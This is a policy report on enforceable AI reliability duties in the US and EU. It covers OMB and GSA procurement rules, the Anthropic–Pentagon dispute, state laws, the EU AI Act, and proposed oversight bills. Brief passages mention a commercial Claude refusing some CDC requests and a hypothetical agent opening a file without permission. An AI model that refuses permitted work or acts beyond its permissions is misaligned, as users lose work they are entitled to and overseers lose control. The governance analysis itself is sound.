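Most AI duties US officials can enforce in late 2026 require companies to tell the truth, hand over documents or follow plans they wrote themselves. Hardly any require a system to work a stated share of the time. An enforceable duty needs a test for compliance, someone entitled to check, and a legal consequence for failing. The Accord and the review arrangement under Executive Order 14409 have no penalties, so neither qualifies. Purchasing rules, state and European laws, consumer protection and liability come closer, though each has gaps.

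### What agencies must do before they use AI

The broadest federal duty to test AI falls on the government itself. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually called M-25-21, sets minimum practices for agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to government services. The benefits agent would almost certainly qualify. The examiner's signature would not exempt it, because AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

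Before deployment, the agency has to test the agent in a way that reflects the outcomes the agency expects in real use. If the vendor won't let the agency inspect the model, the agency can query it and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency also has to write an impact assessment. A staff member who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the agent is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, and offer applicants a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

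Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. But the memorandum doesn't set a minimum level of performance. Suppose the benefits agency tests 1,000 claims and finds 20 wrongful denials, which is 200 times its target rate. It could still meet the testing requirement if it wrote a plan to reduce the risk and an official accepted the remaining risk. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but they decide what that level is.

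An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

OMB can ask for proof of compliance, but the public has no right to enforce the memorandum, as with most executive orders. If an agency denied a claim that an untested agent had processed, the applicant could still appeal under benefits law. The memorandum's practices have at least proved durable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that they closely resemble the ones agencies followed under Biden.

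### What agencies must ask of vendors

OMB issued a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, on the same day in April 2025. That December it added a third, M-26-04, to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". According to *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the order is meant to ensure that the language models agencies buy "produce reliable outputs" free of ideological bias. New contracts must require models to be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued guidance that passes these principles on to its contracting staff.

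Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. An agency may ask for more, such as the vendor's instructions to the model, the results and methods of its bias tests, and benchmark scores for accuracy on ambiguous questions. Together these cover part of what an outsider needs to check a reliability claim, but neither list includes the number of runs, the definition of failure or a full record of the failures testers found.

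The memorandum tells agencies to make these requirements "material" to payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. This may also make a vendor liable under the False Claims Act if it knowingly lies about compliance, and the Act allows the government to recover three times its losses. But a vendor whose model gets one date in fifty wrong doesn't risk the contract as long as it keeps trying to fix the problem. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

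The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed stronger requirements in March. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government run its own benchmarks on the live system at any time, keep the questions secret, and suspend use until the vendor resolved performance problems. Vendors would have had seven days to report any change that materially reduced the system's performance or truthfulness. They would also have had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. Thirty days would barely give the benefits agency time to repeat part of its 30,000-claim test.

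Industry objected to the draft, and GSA published a narrower one in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new clause applies only where a language model processes government data, and it protects trade secrets. A vendor would owe the costs of removing its system only if it received written notice that it had violated the neutrality and truthfulness principles and then failed to fix the violation. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that the clause would also reach further down the supply chain, binding developers and operators who never signed the main contract.

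No vendor has to follow the June text yet. The official notice, the General Services Administration's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), calls it a draft for gathering feedback, and GSA took comments until 3 August.

An agency can put a reliability target into its own contract without waiting for GSA. The benefits agency could allow its agent 20 wrong recommendations to deny per 10,000 claims, have examiners decide 5,000 claims again each month, and cut the vendor's payment whenever they found 17 or more errors. A vendor exactly at the limit would lose money through bad luck in about 3% of months, and a vendor with twice the permitted error rate would lose money in about 78%. The clause would have a test, a checker and a penalty, but it would also take a lot of examiners' time, which may be why such clauses are not standard.

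### Anthropic and the Pentagon

GSA's March draft also required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing work because of a vendor's own policies. The June version dropped the broad licence. Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had just had a serious dispute over almost the same wording.

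Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

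One of Anthropic's reasons was reliability. The company believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values, a reason that would hold however much the model improved.

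The Pentagon's main reason was that vendors should not have authority over its decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company in February 2026 that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In a later post quoted by MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

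The government also argued that it could not trust Anthropic to preserve the integrity of its models. This argument reflects a different kind of reliability concern, because a commander needs to know that a system won't refuse an order halfway through an operation. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

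On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that bars a vendor from defence work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite results.

In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. The court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the model was inside a national security system and had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms there. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge added that the department was free to choose another vendor.

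In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on what a vendor does and not on why. (The same court had declined to suspend the designation in April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.)

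Anthropic is therefore excluded from Pentagon contracts but can work with other agencies. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

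Neither ruling depended on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic said publicly that some uses were beyond what today's technology can "safely and reliably do", but it gave no failure rate. The Pentagon's own directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, so if the Pentagon used another vendor's model for this work, it would be checking a product it had bought itself.

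An engineer would probably read Anthropic's restriction as a statement of operating conditions, like a copier maker's warning that its figures assume dry paper. A developer is well placed to say which uses its evidence about a model covers. A buyer may have good reasons to use the model outside those conditions, and it knows the terrain and the enemy better than the developer does. But it then needs new evidence for the new use, which its authority to decide doesn't provide.

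### Publishing a plan and following it

State laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and keep to it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model before release. They must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

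Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a specific test before every release to check whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the developer skips the test, the attorney general has a clear case. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, a breach is hard to show, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to write vaguely. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

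SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not cover a model that misreads one benefits form in fifty, no matter how many people those separate errors harm.

New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring report that on 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead the act's enforcement. The unit will also supply technical expertise for other investigations. Without the expertise to read an evaluation, prosecutors would struggle to show that a company ran it badly.

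Two California bills dealt with who checks AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and that certified developers get a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI but has so far not imposed a general ban. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers onerous. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, GovWin IQ expected states to contest the order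 and advised contractors to stay flexible. New York was still preparing to enforce its AI law almost a year later, so developers would be unwise to ignore it.

### Europe's duty to perform

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to perform reliably. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must include the system's accuracy level and how the provider measured it. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the Act would cover a European version of the benefits agent.

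The word "appropriate" leaves the threshold open, as in American policy. The declaration is more useful because an authority can check it. If a provider declares that its agent is 99% accurate on scanned claims, an authority can test the agent on some scanned claims and compare. Most providers assess their own compliance before sale, but national authorities can later demand documents and order corrections. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

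These duties do not yet apply to most high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The rules for general-purpose models started earlier. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The duties concern how a developer manages risk. Like SB 53, they set no failure rate.

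### False claims and injuries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about any product, so it is the most direct US check on advertised reliability figures. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text. Workado had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

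The FTC's power over deceptive claims doesn't require anyone to make a reliable product. A company whose product was 53% accurate would have been within the law if it had advertised that figure. Nor is it a testable claim to call an agent "remarkably dependable". The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

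The same power can make some voluntary promises enforceable. The FTC has long treated companies that break their published privacy policies as deceiving their customers. It could try the same argument against a developer that publishes a safety policy and ignores it, if the promise mattered to customers.

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. In an investigation, the agency can demand internal documents, so it may learn things that system cards leave out. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

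Product liability law requires products to perform safely, but it can be enforced only after somebody is hurt. In most American states, an injured person can recover damages by showing that a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Negligence is a separate ground for a claim, and a company's failure to run a cheap, well-known test could be useful evidence of it.

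Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old user to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The parties settled, so the case produced no verdict on what a safe chatbot must do. By November 2026 Character.AI was in bankruptcy proceedings, and plaintiffs can collect damages only to the extent that a defendant can pay.

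A person who loses money but suffers no physical injury often cannot recover under product liability law. This limit excludes many ordinary AI failures, including a wrongly denied benefit. Europe's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and lets a court presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But it too is limited to harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data.

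### How well companies kept earlier promises

Before these laws, governments relied on companies' promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023. They wrote a rubric for each commitment and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed.

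OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little above 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The study measures whether outsiders could confirm that companies kept their commitments, and for about half of what the rubric looked for, they couldn't. A zero doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected, because a company with excellent security would also get a zero if it published nothing about it. Outsiders may also be unable to check the Accord's signers if their auditors report only to company boards.

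A later promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and four more joined afterwards. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by 2025. It probably helped compliance that anyone can verify that a document exists, but the count doesn't show whether the companies followed their frameworks. SB 53 now gives one state, California, the power to check whether they do.

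### The duties compared

| Instrument | What it requires | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agencies test high-impact AI before use, with no set pass mark | The agency and OMB | The agency must stop the use, unless it has a waiver |
| M-26-04 | Vendors supply documents and correct violations of the truthfulness and neutrality principles | The purchasing agency | The agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses |
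| GSA clause | Would add duties on data, neutrality and truthfulness | The purchasing agency | Nothing yet, because it is a draft |
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
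| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems perform at an "appropriate" level, and providers declare their accuracy, from December 2027 at the earliest | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Developers evaluate models and reduce serious risks | The European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| FTC Act | Companies have evidence for factual claims | The FTC | An order, then fines for violating it |
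| Product liability | Products are free of defects that cause injury | Courts, after someone is hurt | Damages |

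## Should reliability standards be made binding, and who would set and check them?

The leading proposals for binding AI standards in the United States would have federal officials test models, set minimum safety requirements or suspend a model in an emergency. None would require a company to measure how often its system fails. They also focus on catastrophic risks from a handful of developers, so they would not cover the benefits agent's ordinary mistakes. The dispute is mostly about who should write the rules for those developers, who should check compliance, and whether anyone but the company may stop a release.

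### The case for voluntary standards

The Trump administration prefers voluntary standards because companies can adopt them quickly and they cost industry little. The Accord's signers agreed to hire auditors and write minimum standards within ten weeks of signing. Legislation can be much slower. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents count. If Congress had ordered an AI rule at the same time, it would have done so before ChatGPT was released.

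In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump has since praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. A single binding standard would also avoid the 50 different sets of rules that CCIA argues against.

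Under voluntary standards, a company can drop a commitment as quickly as it made it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers can now revise their safety commitments "at will". It also disputes that the present arrangement is light, claiming that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for regulation, so its word "regularly" should be read with some caution, but the administration did require Anthropic to suspend access to a model. A company that might receive such an order could reasonably prefer a published rule, even a strict one.

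### Whether the science is ready

Other critics of binding standards object that nobody knows how to write a good one yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex.

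This is a serious objection to any law that names a particular test. If Congress had made SWE-bench Pro the official coding test when OpenAI recommended it in early 2026, companies would soon have had to pass a test with hundreds of broken tasks.

But a law can require a company to state how its system performs and supply the evidence, as Europe's accuracy declarations will, without naming a test. Methods are also much more mature for some failures than for others. The benefits agency could count wrongful denials today if it paid enough examiners, but Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Immature methods are therefore a stronger objection to the catastrophic-risk standards that Congress is considering than to standards for ordinary reliability, which hardly anyone has proposed.

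Waiting may not help much either, because somebody has to pay for better methods. Conrad Stosz of the evaluation group Transluce argued in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* that companies respond very quickly to incentives once someone has clearly defined safety. Khan worries more about the order in which Congress acts. If it cancels state laws at once but the federal tests take years to develop, developers will face neither in the meantime.

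### Who could stop a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, and would remain liable for severe harms. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

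OpenAI wants several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep one government censor from standing between a company and its customers. She mainly criticizes the requirement because it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI had enough staff for 12 evaluations a year and developers submitted 18 models, a third could be released without an evaluation. She suggests that a missed deadline could instead trigger a short extension. Liability after the fact also does little about a catastrophe, since damages can't undo it.

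Anthropic took the opposite position eight days later. According to Khan, it proposed aviation-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

Under ARI's blueprint, named senior officials could order an immediate halt to development or deployment in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects such orders to be rare, because each developer's own safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping.

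The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes provisional orders that last up to 45 days and final orders that last up to 90 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violated an order could owe $10 million per violation per day. The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would protect companies from improvised orders.

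### Who writes the standard

In ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the safety frameworks of developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The safety margin could rise from one cycle to the next but never fall. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could make it the new minimum for everyone. This would stop companies from backsliding, but it might discourage a developer from revealing its best results, since it would then have to match them in every later cycle. A developer that was ahead of its rivals might instead have an incentive to reveal them.

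The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The largest developers would also need an outside verifier to judge whether their risk mitigation is "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". How strict this test is depends on how the verifier weighs benefits against risk. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 million a year, and almost any successful commercial model would pass on that basis. Aircraft makers, by contrast, must meet a limit on catastrophic failures however useful air travel is. The verifier would also need some way to estimate the probability of catastrophic damage.

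Industry could also write the rules under official supervision, through a self-regulatory organisation. FINRA, for example, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Frontier Model Forum could develop into such a body for AI. Its members know the technology better than any agency, and they could update a rule within weeks. But a body for frontier AI would have only a few members, compared with FINRA's thousands, and each rule would need the support of the companies it restricts most. ARI's blueprint rules out a "self-regulating guild" and gives private verifiers no direct role in setting or interpreting standards.

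The table compares the proposals with the Accord. The clearinghouse in the last row comes from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who pays the assessor | Who may stop a deployment | Measured failure rate required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | The companies | The company | The company | No |
| OpenAI | Congress sets duties; CAISI develops test methods with developers | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire yearly auditors | The developer | No |
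| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | No; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| ARI | A federal regulator | The government at first; later also developers, through a public fund | Senior officials, then a court | No |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, for auditors | Companies that opt in | Not among its four recommendations | Not among its four recommendations |

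ARI comes closest to asking for an operating statistic. It proposes that developers report each quarter how much of their AI research runs without people, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person reviewed. Regulators could then see how much of this work people check, but they would not learn how often it is wrong.

### Government examiners or private auditors

ARI would begin with government examiners because it thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists. Some would test models, while others would continuously inspect each developer's practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers could join later, one type of risk at a time. At first, each developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government. In the last phase, it would have two, one it chose and one the government assigned. Government staff would still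 do some of the examinations, and only they would judge whether a developer's framework was good enough.

Khan argues for this order by comparing AI with cloud computing. The government uses private assessors for cloud products because there are too many for officials to examine. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so officials could assess them directly, probably sooner than a new industry of private assessors could. Officials could also use classified information more easily. An earlier draft of the House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it receives now. Khan thinks the hardest part would be hiring experts, because AI companies pay them far more.

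The bill's sponsors prefer private verifiers. In answers to questions about the draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have left agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. *Check Before Launch*, from Third Way, a centrist think tank that wants mandatory vetting, likewise warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. CAISI has already stopped publishing its assessments because officials told it to. This is a reason to protect examiners' independence and publish their findings, whoever employs them.

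Private auditors are usually paid by the companies they assess, and an auditor with one large client may hesitate to fail it. The Federation would have companies pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Participating companies could not choose their own auditors, but because the fees are opt-in, a company that expects a bad report could stay out.

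ARI would pass developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate examiners, and cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. A tight cap might be impossible in such a small market. A verifier that worked equally for five developers and had no other income would get 20% of its revenue from each.

An auditor's independence also depends on what a company's employees feel free to say. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026, and CNBC reports that two of them believed it was for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI's blueprint calls for whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

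California has started to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Such standards would matter more than the register, since a qualified auditor can still perform a superficial audit.

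### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

The Accord's four layers resemble the financial checks at large public companies, which have internal controls, staff who check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. But financial auditors have two kinds of support that the Accord's auditors do not.

The first is a shared set of accounting rules. According to *Financial Assurance*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), a private non-profit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules and the SEC recognises them as "generally accepted". If a company takes an order in December and delivers in January, the rules determine which year the revenue counts towards. AI auditors have no equivalent. If an agent opens a file without permission, notices its mistake and closes the file, one auditor might record a failure and another a successful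 recovery.

The second is a regulator for the auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how, in the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors, so payment by the client can work if somebody inspects the auditor, but the Accord assigns nobody to do this.

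At large American public companies, financial auditors give an opinion on both the controls and the accounts, and they can ask a bank to confirm how much money the company holds there. If the accounts are wrong, the auditor has reason to doubt the controls. Under the Accord, auditors assess only the controls. The nearest equivalent to auditing the accounts would be to count how often the model did something it should not have.

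A full set of such institutions would make two auditors' reports comparable. AI auditing would still be less dependable than confirming a company's past cash balance with its bank, because a model's future behaviour is harder to verify.

### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. A binding AI law would therefore need some Republican support to pass, and much more if Trump vetoed it.

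The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

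The main change concerns state laws. The July version would have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Trahan's November outline would override only state laws that are less protective than the federal one, so companies would still face different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argued at a December panel that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

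Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state required developers to publish failure rates but did not require outside verifiers, a court might struggle to decide whether that law was stricter than the federal one.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other bills and plans, including these:

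- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.
- **AI Kill Switch Act.** Companies would have to be able to shut down their AI systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.
- **SAFE AI Act.** NIST would lead a process to test and verify models.
- **AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act.** Victims of hacking by AI agents could sue the agents' developers and operators.
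- **Stop Rogue AI Act.** NIST would write and maintain standards for the secure use of agents by organisations.

As the law firm describes them, none of them sets a failure rate. The Stop Rogue AI Act would probably be the most relevant to the benefits agency, because it covers organisations that use agents as well as companies that build them. But it deals with security, not with wrong decisions.

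### How voluntary standards become binding

Binding standards can also come from outside Congress. The history of steam boilers shows how a private safety practice can turn into law. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and how it grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

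American states went further after a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules two years later. By 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a model code, and many states made it compulsory by citing it in their own laws, which set the penalties.

Boiler inspectors had two advantages over AI auditors. They could measure a plate's thickness and the pressure it had to withstand. The German association both inspected and insured boilers, so it could lose money if it missed a fault, whereas an auditor under the Accord has no such financial stake.

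The FRONTIER Act would also give standards legal force by reference, because it would require developers' frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. The standards that companies are now writing for the Accord could therefore become part of a federal duty, so how well they are written matters even while they are voluntary.

A large customer can make a standard binding on its suppliers by buying only products that meet it. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. The evaluation would cover the system as deployed, with its safeguards, rather than the model alone. Reliability claims should also be about the deployed system. If agencies required a measured failure rate as well, vendors who wanted their business would have to produce one, even without new regulation of AI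 companies.

**Insurance.** Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute for AI audits, expects insurers to demand independent evaluations before they cover companies that rely heavily on AI. "Insurance moves fast," he says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. (An AI insurance company is among his institute's funders.)

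Insurers have an unusually direct interest in failure rates. Suppose an agent will do a million tasks a year and each failure costs $1,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about one in 1,000, so an insurer might have to allow for $1 million in annual losses. After 30,000 such tests, that figure drops to $100,000, so the vendor could save money by running the extra tests. But a faulty update to a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, and an insurer that can't spread this risk may exclude AI from its policies.

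In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and usual industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. If most frontier developers adopt the Accord's controls, an injured person could cite them when suing a developer that did not. Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* to offer companies legal clarity in return for verification. ARI would give companies no immunity, whatever an examination found.

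Following the usual practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not yet supply radios. By the same reasoning, a court could fault an AI developer for skipping a cheap and effective test even if none of its competitors ran it.
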